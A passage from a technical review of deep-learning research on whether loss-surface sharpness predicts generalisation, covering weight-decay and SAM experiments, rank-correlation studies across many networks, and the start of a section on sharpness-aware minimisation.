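| WideResNet, evaluation mode | 9.8 × 10⁻¹² | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,200 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the spectral norm is the size of the largest eigenvalue. For the WideResNet, weight decay made the spectral norm almost 30 times larger in training mode and nearly 1,000 times larger in evaluation mode. The Frobenius figures make more sense as mean squared eigenvalues, whose square roots grow by factors similar to those of the spectral norm. If the figures in the last row were actual Frobenius norms, the norm would have grown five million times, which is possible only if most of the 36.5 million eigenvalues were about as large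 as the largest.

Batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and variance in training mode and stored estimates in evaluation mode. Granziol argues for evaluation mode because the network makes predictions in that mode. The choice changed the contrast from a factor of 30 to a factor of 1,000, so a Hessian figure for a batch-normalised network means little unless the paper states which mode was used.

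Confidence may not be the only cause of these differences. With batch normalisation, halving the weights of the preceding layer leaves the outputs unchanged but quadruples the curvature along those weights, so weight decay would raise the Hessian norms of these networks even if their confidence stayed the same. Granziol considers rescaling a weak objection because gradients depend on scale too, gradient descent works anyway, and practitioners do not rescale networks mid-training. But weight decay does change the scale of the weights during training, so the objection still applies here. The results count against the idea that weight decay helps by lowering the raw curvature, but they do not show how much of the extra sharpness came from lower confidence and how much from smaller weights.

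For a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, test loss exceeded training loss by 1.89 without weight decay and by 1.57 with it, although the regularised network was again sharper.

Granziol also compared optimisers on VGG-16, a plain convolutional network. Gadam, which combines Adam with weight decay and averages the weights over training, beat ordinary stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-100, although its solution had a spectral norm almost 40 times larger. Both runs fitted over 99.6% of the training images. The optimisers used different amounts and forms of weight decay, so this comparison is less closely matched. In *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, Granziol and Baskerville (2020) repeat the warning that Hessian norms can be misleading when comparing optimisers, and doubt that two-dimensional heatmaps represent a space with millions of dimensions.

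### The matched-seed experiments

Mason-Williams and colleagues used measures that are less sensitive to the scale of the layers, and repeated every comparison with ten seeds. For each seed, the networks being compared started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. The six training conditions were no regularisation, SAM, data augmentation, augmentation with SAM, weight decay, and weight decay with SAM. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the first two also on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Every run lasted 100 epochs.

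They measured sharpness in three ways. The Fisher-Rao norm describes how sensitive the loss is to a change in the scale of the weights. For a network with M layers of weights and raw outputs fₖ, its usual form is

M × √(average over examples of (Σₖ fₖ ∂ℓ/∂fₖ)²)

The paper's printed formula omits the square, but without the square the quantity under the root would be negative for a network that classifies every example correctly. In the one-weight classifier, the norm is z(1 − p), which falls from 0.24 at a margin of 2 to 0.00045 at a margin of 10.

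If wₛ holds the last-layer weights for class s, and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for classes s and t, Relative Flatness is

Σₛ Σₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × trace(Hₛₜ)

where ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the dot product. It grew out of a simpler measure by Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, who multiplied a layer's squared norm by the trace or largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. Rescaling a whole layer leaves this product unchanged, but Petzka and colleagues point out that rescaling a single neuron can still change it.

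For cross-entropy, Relative Flatness simplifies to the average over examples of

‖h‖² × Σₛ pₛ‖wₛ − w̄‖²

where h is the input to the last layer, pₛ the predicted probability of class s, and w̄ the average of the class weights, with the probabilities as weights in that average. If a network gives nearly all the probability to one class, w̄ is nearly the same as that class's weights and the score is close to zero. The true label does not appear in the formula.

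The third measure, SAM sharpness, is the average absolute change in loss over 100 small perturbations of the weights, divided by the radius ρ. It isn't corrected for layer scale. Because it uses absolute changes, it also reflects the slope of the loss wherever training has not reached a minimum. None of the three definitions includes logit normalisation, and in the one-weight example all three measures fall as the margin grows from 2 to 10.

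The table shows the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper defines the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, so adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 |
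| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularised network was the flattest on all three measures and the least accurate. To check whether these differences were consistent, Mason-Williams and colleagues applied one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to the ten paired differences. The test ranks the differences by size to determine whether those in the predicted direction outweigh the rest. They adjusted the results for testing three sharpness measures at once. Every regularised condition was significantly sharper than the unregularised one on all three measures, and all except weight decay alone were significantly more accurate.

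For most of these results, the paper reports an effect size of 1.0, the largest possible, which means that all ten pairs differed in the same direction. This measure does not show how large the differences were.

### Sharpness and training loss

Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex a function the network has learned, for example how tight and irregular its boundaries between classes are. They base this partly on small experiments with points on two circles. In their view, regularisation leads to a more structured function, which does better on new data and happens to be sharper. But the table also fits a simpler explanation, that the networks with high scores had more training loss left.

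Only the two conditions with augmentation left training images misclassified, and only those two had Relative Flatness in the thousands. The main tables do not list training losses, but training accuracy sets a lower limit on them. A network that misclassifies an example gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The average training loss was therefore at least 0.007 with augmentation and at least 0.016 with augmentation and SAM. For the unregularised network, the paper reports a training loss of 0.0001 in a later experiment with the same settings and five seeds.

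The training loss thus rose by a factor of at least 70 with augmentation and 160 with augmentation and SAM. Relative Flatness rose by factors of 84 and 144. If the last-layer weights and features stay about the same size, Relative Flatness grows roughly in proportion to the probability that a confident network gives to wrong classes, so the simpler explanation would predict increases of this size. The paper notes that networks need longer to lower the loss on augmented data. Training every condition to the same loss, instead of for the same number of epochs, would help to separate the two explanations.

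The ViT is a more extreme case. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised its test accuracy from 61.0% to 72.4% and its Relative Flatness from 347 to 38,466. But its training accuracy fell from 100% to 73.7%, so the augmented network was far from a minimum.

Unfinished training also raised the scores of networks with lower test accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256, weight decay lowered VGG-19's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.5% to 83.6% and its training accuracy from 100% to 98.8%, while its Relative Flatness rose from 0.8 to 237.

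The four conditions without augmentation are easier to compare because all reached 100% training accuracy. Small differences in confidence could still produce the reported differences in sharpness. At a large margin z, the curvature is about e^(−z), so it doubles when the margin drops from 10 to 9.3. Weight decay alone doubled the Fisher-Rao norm and nearly doubled Relative Flatness, with almost no effect on accuracy, as one would expect from a regulariser that mainly limits the size of the outputs.

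SAM raised test accuracy by 7.4 percentage points while Relative Flatness doubled and the Fisher-Rao norm tripled, so lower flatness scores evidently did not cause the gain. The result also doesn't show that sharpness helped, because a slightly less confident network would get a higher score anyway.

The choice of images for the measurements matters less than one might expect. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the augmented networks on augmented images and all the others on the originals, so strictly speaking they compared different loss surfaces. When they repeated the measurement on the original images for ResNet-18, Relative Flatness hardly changed, rising from 2,903 to 2,973 with augmentation and from 4,971 to 5,105 with augmentation and SAM. SAM sharpness fell from 0.19 to 0.016 with augmentation and from 0.13 to 0.020 with augmentation and SAM. Both values were still far above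 the unregularised value of 0.000014, but the order of the two augmented conditions had reversed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, who use unaugmented images throughout, set stricter conditions in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They measured sharpness with and without logit normalisation, and included only networks with a training error of at most 1%. The ResNet-18 with augmentation and SAM had a training error of 2.3%, so it would not have met this limit.

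In the matched-seed data, too, the flattest network is not always the worst. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with other learning rates and batch sizes. Among the unregularised networks alone, flatter networks tended to perform better.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Test accuracy | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 256 | 72.0% | 34.6 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 76.7% | 27.9 |
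| 0.01 | 256 | 83.8% | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 85.0% | 8.8 |

Within each of these settings, adding a regulariser still made the network sharper, which is the opposite of the trend across settings. Pooling the networks could hide this reversal. The learning rate also affects how far the training loss falls in 100 epochs, so confidence may contribute to the trend across settings too.

### Accuracy, calibration and test loss

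The main tables report accuracy and expected calibration error, but not test loss. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.186 for the unregularised ResNet-18 and 0.014 for the one trained with augmentation and SAM. Because the regularised network was both more accurate and better calibrated, it very probably had a lower test loss.

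The effect of regularisation on CIFAR-100 is harder to judge. Weight decay lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy slightly, from 53.0% to 52.1%, but cut the calibration error from 0.220 to 0.099. Relative Flatness rose from 32 to 137. The regularised network may well have had a lower test loss despite its higher test error. The paper's generalisation gap would not show this, because it is based only on accuracy.

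In the tables, augmentation with SAM also raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as noisy or heavily compressed ones, from 58.6% to 71.4%. It reduced disagreement between two runs with different seeds from 28% of test images to 7%. Both measures depend on which class the network predicts, so a change in confidence alone cannot explain the gains.

### The SAM radius

SAM searches for a higher loss within a radius ρ of the current weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied ρ for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with ten seeds per setting.

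| Radius ρ | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 100% | 0.023 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 74.2% | 100% | 0.082 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 77.4% | 100% | 0.065 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 93.3% | 8.71 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 64.5% | 14.8 | 4,156 |

The paper concludes that sharpness often rises with performance, up to a radius at which performance collapses. But most of the increase in sharpness happens in one step, between radii of 0.05 and 0.25, where the network stops fitting all its training images. Before that step, test accuracy rose by more than seven points while Relative Flatness stayed between 22 and 75. At the smallest radius, the network was flatter and more accurate than without SAM. A researcher who tried only that radius would have concluded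 that SAM works by finding flatter minima, the opposite of what the result at 0.05 alone would suggest.

### The TinyImageNet exceptions

The pattern holds only partly on TinyImageNet. These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Relative Flatness needed more memory than an 80 GB GPU had, so only two measures were left. The results below are for ResNet-18.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | SAM sharpness | Fisher-Rao norm |
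|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 50.3% | about 100% | 0.00032 | 0.479 |
| SAM | 53.7% | about 100% | 0.00031 | 0.427 |
| Weight decay | 50.3% | about 100% | 0.00023 | 0.998 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 53.9% | about 100% | 0.00038 | 0.736 |
| Augmentation | 50.8% | 70.8% | 1.68 | 25.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 52.0% | 68.8% | 1.45 | 25.2 |

SAM alone made the network more accurate and slightly flatter on both measures. The paper's significance table lists both decreases in sharpness as not significant because it uses a one-sided test for increases, which can't detect decreases. The fall in the Fisher-Rao norm was more than ten times its standard error, so it was probably real. Weight decay alone raised one measure of sharpness and lowered the other. The most accurate network, trained with weight decay and SAM, was sharper than the unregularised one on both measures.

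For VGG-19, the paper describes networks trained with SAM, with or without weight decay, as flatter than the baseline, but its table gives them slightly higher average sharpness on both measures. These increases are not significant. Augmentation made VGG-19 much sharper and lowered its test accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%. The augmented network fitted only 79% of the training images, and the paper suggests that it needed more training.

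### Networks trained on random labels

To test the complexity interpretation directly, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, which should require a very irregular function. ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy every time, with five seeds per condition, and its final training loss rose only from 0.000100 to 0.000109.

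| Random labels | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 108 | 38.6 |
| 60% | 204 | 45.0 |
| 100% | 283 | 47.1 |

The number of training labels that differ from the originals explains most of the large increase in the Fisher-Rao norm, whatever the shape of the function. The paper measured sharpness with the original labels, not the ones the networks had learned. On the original labels, these networks are confidently wrong about many images and are not at a minimum. If a network is wrong on a share q of the images, by an output gap of g, the norm is about 21 × g × √q, where 21 is the paper's count of layers. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten classes, q would be 18% in the 20% condition and 90% in the 100% condition, so the norm should grow by a factor of about 2.2. The measured factor was 2.6.

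Relative Flatness avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include the labels. Memorising 50,000 random labels raised it by 40% at nearly the same training loss. This is the best evidence in these experiments that sharpness can reflect what a network has learned and not just how far its loss has fallen. But the increase is small, so greater complexity is unlikely to explain the 84-fold increase with augmentation. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationship between the regulariser, the learned function and the geometry remains unresolved.

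### Wider plots and sharper scores

The paper also plots the loss around its networks with filter normalisation, on grids of 51 by 51 points. The plots often show regularised networks in broader basins, at least in some directions, although the same networks are significantly sharper by the sharpness measures. The paper attributes this mismatch to the limits of two-dimensional slices.

The length of the steps may explain it just as well. In the one-weight example, the confident classifier has much lower curvature at its trained weight than the other classifier. But a step that turns a correct answer into an equally confident wrong one raises the confident classifier's loss to 10 and the other's only to 2.1. The plots run from −1 to 1 on both axes, and at 1 every filter has moved by its own norm, far enough to change many predictions. The measures describe the surface very close to the trained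 weights. An overconfident network's loss could therefore be flat in a tiny region around those weights and rise steeply beyond it, so that the network scores as flatter but looks narrower in a plot.

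## Correlation between sharpness and test performance across many networks

A matched comparison shows the effect of one regulariser on one kind of network. To find out whether sharpness correlates with test performance more widely, researchers train dozens or thousands of networks with different settings, measure the sharpness and test performance of each, and compare how the networks rank on the two measures. These studies follow the approach of *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which used more than 10,000 networks.

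### Kendall's tau

Most of these studies report a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, or τ. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the sharper network also has the higher test error. With M networks there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (M(M − 1)/2)

The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows four invented networks.

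| Network | Sharpness | Test error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 7% | 0.35 |
| C | 3 | 6% | 0.25 |
| D | 4 | 9% | 0.30 |

The four networks form six pairs. Sharpness and test error rank every pair in the same order except B and C, where C is sharper but makes fewer mistakes, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Sharpness and test loss rank only C and D in the same order, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. The flatter networks here generally make fewer mistakes but are more confident in them. A correlation between sharpness and test error therefore doesn't establish whether sharpness correlates with test loss.

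The share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means that sharpness orders 70% of the pairs correctly. The size of the differences does not affect τ. Chance can also move τ away from zero in small collections. If sharpness and test error were unrelated, τ for 50 networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so a value of 0.15 would be very weak evidence of a correlation.

### Two hypotheses, and what a correlation leaves open

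Andriushchenko and colleagues separate two versions of the claim that flat minima generalise. Under the strong hypothesis, sharpness correlates highly with test performance, so it can rank networks, and the link may be causal. Under the weak hypothesis, the flattest networks do well, but sharp networks may do well too. A low τ counts against the strong hypothesis but not necessarily the weak one, because τ could be modest even if the flattest networks all had low test error, provided that test error varied widely among the sharp ones.

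A high τ would not prove that flatness improves test performance. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting can change both sharpness and test performance without either affecting the other. The learning rate may be one such setting. If larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions and separately improve test performance, flatness and test performance will correlate even if flatness has no effect.

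Pooling different kinds of networks causes another problem. Suppose someone trains three networks without a regulariser and three with it.

| Group | Sharpness | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 1, 2, 3 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 |
| Regularised | 4, 5, 6 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 |

Within each group, the flatter network always has the lower test loss, so τ is 1. Pooling the groups gives 15 pairs, six within groups and nine across them. In all nine pairs across groups, the flatter network has the higher test loss, so the pooled τ is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2. The flattest network has a higher test loss than every regularised one.

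The reversal grows with the number of groups, because a larger share of pairs then lies across groups. With two large groups arranged like this, τ approaches 0, and with four it approaches −0.5, even though sharpness still ranks the networks correctly within each group. A regularised and an unregularised network belong to different groups, so a strong correlation among networks that share a regulariser doesn't justify comparing their basins.

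### Jiang and colleagues' 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination, which gave 3⁷, or 2,187, networks. Five repetitions and a further set trained on photographs of house numbers brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01 and discarded the few that never reached it. They note that without a common stopping point, the training loss alone could predict how well a network generalises.

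They compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap, defined as test error minus training error rather than as a difference in loss. Nearly all the networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly, so this gap is close to the test error.

To limit the effect of shared causes, they also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, averaged it over all values of the other six, and then averaged the results for all seven settings. In their collection, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would have a pooled τ of 0.36, but only 0.11 on this stricter average.

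The sharpness measures depend on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error reaches 10%. In a sharp network, this distance is small. One version scales the move to the size of each weight. The table compares two sharpness measures with three measures based on the size of the weights. Path norm is calculated by multiplying the squared weights along each route from input to output, adding up the products and taking the square root.

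| Measure | Learning rate | Weight decay | Dropout | Average over seven settings | Pooled τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Sharpness bound, unscaled | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.52 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.76 | −0.43 | −0.54 |

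Sharpness measures did best overall in this large study, which remains the strongest result in their favour. Even here, whether sharpness tracked the benefit of a regulariser depended on the regulariser. Scaled sharpness ordered about 87% of the pairs correctly when only weight decay varied, but 57% when only the dropout rate varied. In the dropout case, the unscaled bound ordered about two thirds of the pairs incorrectly.

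The weight-decay result seems to conflict with the matched comparisons by Granziol and by Mason-Williams and colleagues, where weight decay usually made networks sharper. Two differences in method probably explain much of this. Jiang and colleagues trained every network to about the same loss, which removes much of the variation in confidence. They also measured sharpness through training error, which does not depend on overall confidence, so overconfidence does not make a network look flatter on the scaled measure.

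Jiang and colleagues also tried to test for causation by measuring how much information sharpness carries about the gap when up to two of the training settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, scaled sharpness scored 0.054, compared with 0.0001 for a random measure and 0.164 for the true gap with a small amount of noise added. Sharpness therefore carried some information of its own, but not much. The test can't exclude a shared cause among the other five settings, and they call their approach only a small step towards establishing causes.

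### Failures hidden by averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's results across experimental settings and proposed judging each measure by its worst setting. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth has an average error rate of only 10%, but a theory of generalisation should not fail completely in one setting.

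Each of their tests compared two configurations that differed in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples. Ten random seeds for each configuration gave 100 pairs of networks per test, and they recorded how often the network with the higher value of a measure had the smaller gap. They discarded tests in which the difference in gap was too small to distinguish from noise. All the networks had zero training error, so the gap equalled the test error.

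They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. Every measure was wrong for all the pairs in at least one test. Most measures worked well when the number of training examples changed, but much less well when the depth changed. One flatness measure derived from PAC-Bayes theory worked when the depth went from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Most of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Width had so little effect on test error that only 328 of 4,000 tests passed the noise filter, so the results of many width comparisons in an unfiltered study would be close to random.

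A measure that does badly in the worst of many hundreds of tests may still be useful. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory did fairly well on average. Their results rule out a universal law linking sharpness to test performance, but there could still be a tendency. They did not vary weight decay, dropout or augmentation, so their study provides little evidence about regularisers. Changing the depth, width or data also changes the loss surface, which makes sharpness hard to compare between networks.

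### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture and the same training data. They calculated adaptive sharpness with and without logit normalisation, which removes the effect of overall confidence. In their main measure, each weight can move by at most a fraction ρ of its size, and an optimiser searches for the worst combination of moves. They mostly reported test error, but found similar trends for the generalisation gap.

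The table gives τ between this measure and test error on ordinary test data, at the radii they highlight or the smallest they tried.

| Networks | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 72 CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50 BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
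| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

The 56 ImageNet transformers differed in augmentation, weight decay, learning rate, dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, which is wide enough to test whether sharpness predicts error. When sharpness was measured with logit normalisation, the models trained with dropout and stochastic depth formed one cluster and those trained without them formed another, but the two clusters did not differ consistently in test error.

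Without logit normalisation, the flattest transformers tended to have the highest test error. Normalisation removed that trend, so confidence probably caused much of it. Average-case sharpness with normalisation correlated better with test error, with a τ between 0.42 and 0.46. However, this result did not generalise to transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, for which the same measure gave a τ between −0.11 and −0.25.

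CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions. The 72 models are the original and 71 versions that other researchers fine-tuned with randomly chosen settings. On ImageNet, sharpness hardly predicted test error. On images unlike the training data, the flatter models did worse.

| Test images | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
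| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | −0.47 | −0.51 |

The learning rate may explain this result. Models fine-tuned with larger learning rates were flatter, but they had also moved further from the original CLIP features, which work well on unfamiliar images. If so, the learning rate affected both flatness and test performance, and flatness did no harm by itself. The learning rate could also produce positive correlations. If larger learning rates lower test error when training from scratch, sharpness will seem to predict test error even if it has no effect on it.

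The 50 BERT models avoid this problem because they differ only in their random seed, so differences in settings cannot explain their results. All were trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, so the τ of 0.04 there is unsurprising. HANS, a set of sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words, is a more informative test because the error on one part of it ranged from 45% to 95%. Even so, τ for the main measure was −0.09 with logit normalisation and −0.24 without, and for average-case sharpness at one radius it reached −0.58. These negative values mean that flatter models tended to do worse.

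### Augmentation groups on CIFAR-10

Large models often stop training well short of zero error, where worst-case sharpness partly reflects the slope of the loss. To check whether this was the problem, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation and use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They kept only the networks with at most 1% training error.

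Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. This relationship did not hold across those groups, as in the invented example with two groups. The pooled τ was 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it. Even the correlation within groups may not be causal, because sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, most clearly within the same groups.

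The result also depended on the radius. These are the pooled values for the ResNets and the main measure.

| Radius ρ | With logit normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| 0.002 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.008 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

Logit normalisation strengthened the correlation at small radii and weakened it at the largest. Ordinary sharpness, which doesn't correct for the scale of the weights, correlated with test performance as strongly as any adaptive version, with a τ between 0.14 and 0.30 in every variant.

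For the vision transformers, τ was negative in all 48 combinations of measure and radius, from −0.04 to −0.68. The correlation was not strongly positive even within groups, and networks with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness. In both architectures, the flattest networks were not consistently the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no support for either hypothesis, although they accept that the correlation is clearly positive in restricted settings, such as ResNets with one fixed combination of augmentation and mixup.

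### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser can also break the correlation. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured sharpness the way Keskar and colleagues had. To get networks with very different test accuracy, they added varying numbers of mislabelled images to the training set. A network that also fits the mislabelled images still gets every correctly labelled training image right, but does worse on new images.

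With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, flatter networks had higher test accuracy, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly favours flat regions, the correlation could disappear, even though test accuracy stayed about the same. The correlation weakened less for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

Sharpness also depended on when they measured it. They trained one network for another 1,000 epochs after it reached zero training error at epoch 140. Its sharpness kept falling because it grew more confident, although its predictions stayed the same. Growing confidence changed the sharpness values substantially but had little effect on how well sharpness ranked the networks, presumably because it affected them all similarly.

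As an alternative to flatness, Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability that random weights would produce the same predictions as the trained network. One can think of this probability as the volume of weight space that a function occupies, whereas sharpness describes only the area around one point. It tracked test accuracy closely with all three optimisers.

The mislabelled images make the positive results for both flatness and volume less convincing. By design, the number of wrong labels directly affects both test accuracy and the irregularity of the function. Jiang and colleagues had warned against varying the share of random labels for this reason. A measure that detects memorised errors may not detect the much smaller differences between sensible training methods.

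### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work adds positive results but does not restore a general link between sharpness and test error. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers 24 synthetic-speech detectors trained with either Adam or SAM. Sharper detectors tended to have a higher equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, though the strength of this correlation varied between test sets. The SAM detectors were generally flatter and also performed better, so the difference between the two training methods could explain much of the correlation.

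*Rényi Sharpness* reports that a new measure, based on Rényi entropy, has a higher τ with the gap in loss than existing sharpness measures. But the entropy has an adjustable parameter, and the reported τ is the highest across the parameter values tried. Choosing the parameter after seeing the test results makes any measure look better than it would on new networks.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) correlates sharpness with the gap in accuracy across 27 configurations per architecture, with three seeds each. It reports a separate correlation for each training recipe to avoid the pooling problem. Among models fine-tuned with mixup, sharper ones had smaller gaps, even though the paper reports the best result over several radii. Separating the groups therefore does not always produce a positive correlation.

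Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures change too easily to explain generalisation. In one test with a ResNet-50, cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the test error barely moved. They want anyone proposing a measure to report how such small changes affect it. They accept the objection that a measure should respond to the optimiser, which affects what a network learns, but only where the predictions change too. Their main examples concern norms and PAC-Bayes bounds, so the evidence about sharpness is indirect.

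The most favourable recent results come from Cheng and colleagues, who combine sharpness with a measure of complexity to try to predict the gap between test and training loss (test loss minus training loss). They take all pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and less complex than the other, and measure how often that network has the larger gap. Guessing would give about 50%. Their complexity measures include the norm of the weights and the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's raw outputs on a fixed set of examples after subtracting the average output for each example.

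The study compares the usual local curvature with sharpness at a much larger scale, where random noise changes each weight by about half its size. The table shows the share of wrong predictions for three networks without batch normalisation, with the adaptive trace as the sharpness measure.

| Complexity measure and scale | ResNet-18 | VGG-13 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights, local | 49.5% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
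| Norm of the weights, large scale | 3.4% | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| Function norm, local | 4.1% | 5.4% | 27.7% |
| Function norm, large scale | 1.5% | 3.4% | 31.3% |

For ResNet-18 and VGG-13, predictions from local curvature with the norm of the weights were no better than guessing, but those from large-scale sharpness were wrong in only about 3% of the pairs. The choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue mattered much less than the scale. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, large-scale sharpness had an error rate of 2.1% with the function norm and 29.9% with the norm of the weights. No combination worked well for the WideResNet.

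Confidence may explain part of this success. Cheng and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, so the gap they predict between training and test loss is almost the same as the test loss, which depends on the size of the outputs as well as on the predictions. The function norm measures that size directly, and large-scale sharpness may also reflect it. These measures may therefore be good at ranking networks by test loss but not by test error.

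Cheng and colleagues varied learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum across the networks in each collection. They did not vary augmentation or mixup, which separated the groups in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments.

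## Experiments that push training towards flat or sharp solutions

Intervening in training comes closer to showing how a change in sharpness would affect one network's test loss, which a correlation across many networks can't show. The researcher keeps the architecture and training set fixed, adds a treatment that lowers or raises sharpness, and measures test performance again. Apart from chance, any difference must come from the treatment.

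Researchers can't change sharpness alone, because the changes they make to training can also alter the size of the weights, the confidence of the predictions and the noise in the gradients. If sharpness falls and test accuracy rises, the change in training caused both, and flatness may or may not be the reason accuracy improved. Cases where one changes without the other are often more informative. If a change in training halves the sharpness and test accuracy stays the same, lower sharpness of that kind was not enough to improve accuracy.

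### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM, the best-known method of this kind. They started from a bound on the test loss. With high probability, it is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². They replaced the last term with ordinary weight decay of strength λ, so SAM looks for weights w that minimise

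[max of L(w + ε) over all steps ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ] + λ‖w‖²

Finding the exact maximum before every update would take too long, so SAM approximates it in two steps. It computes the gradient g of the loss on the current batch and moves a distance ρ straight uphill:

ε = ρg/‖g‖

It then computes the gradient at this higher point, but applies it to the original weights, with learning rate η:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

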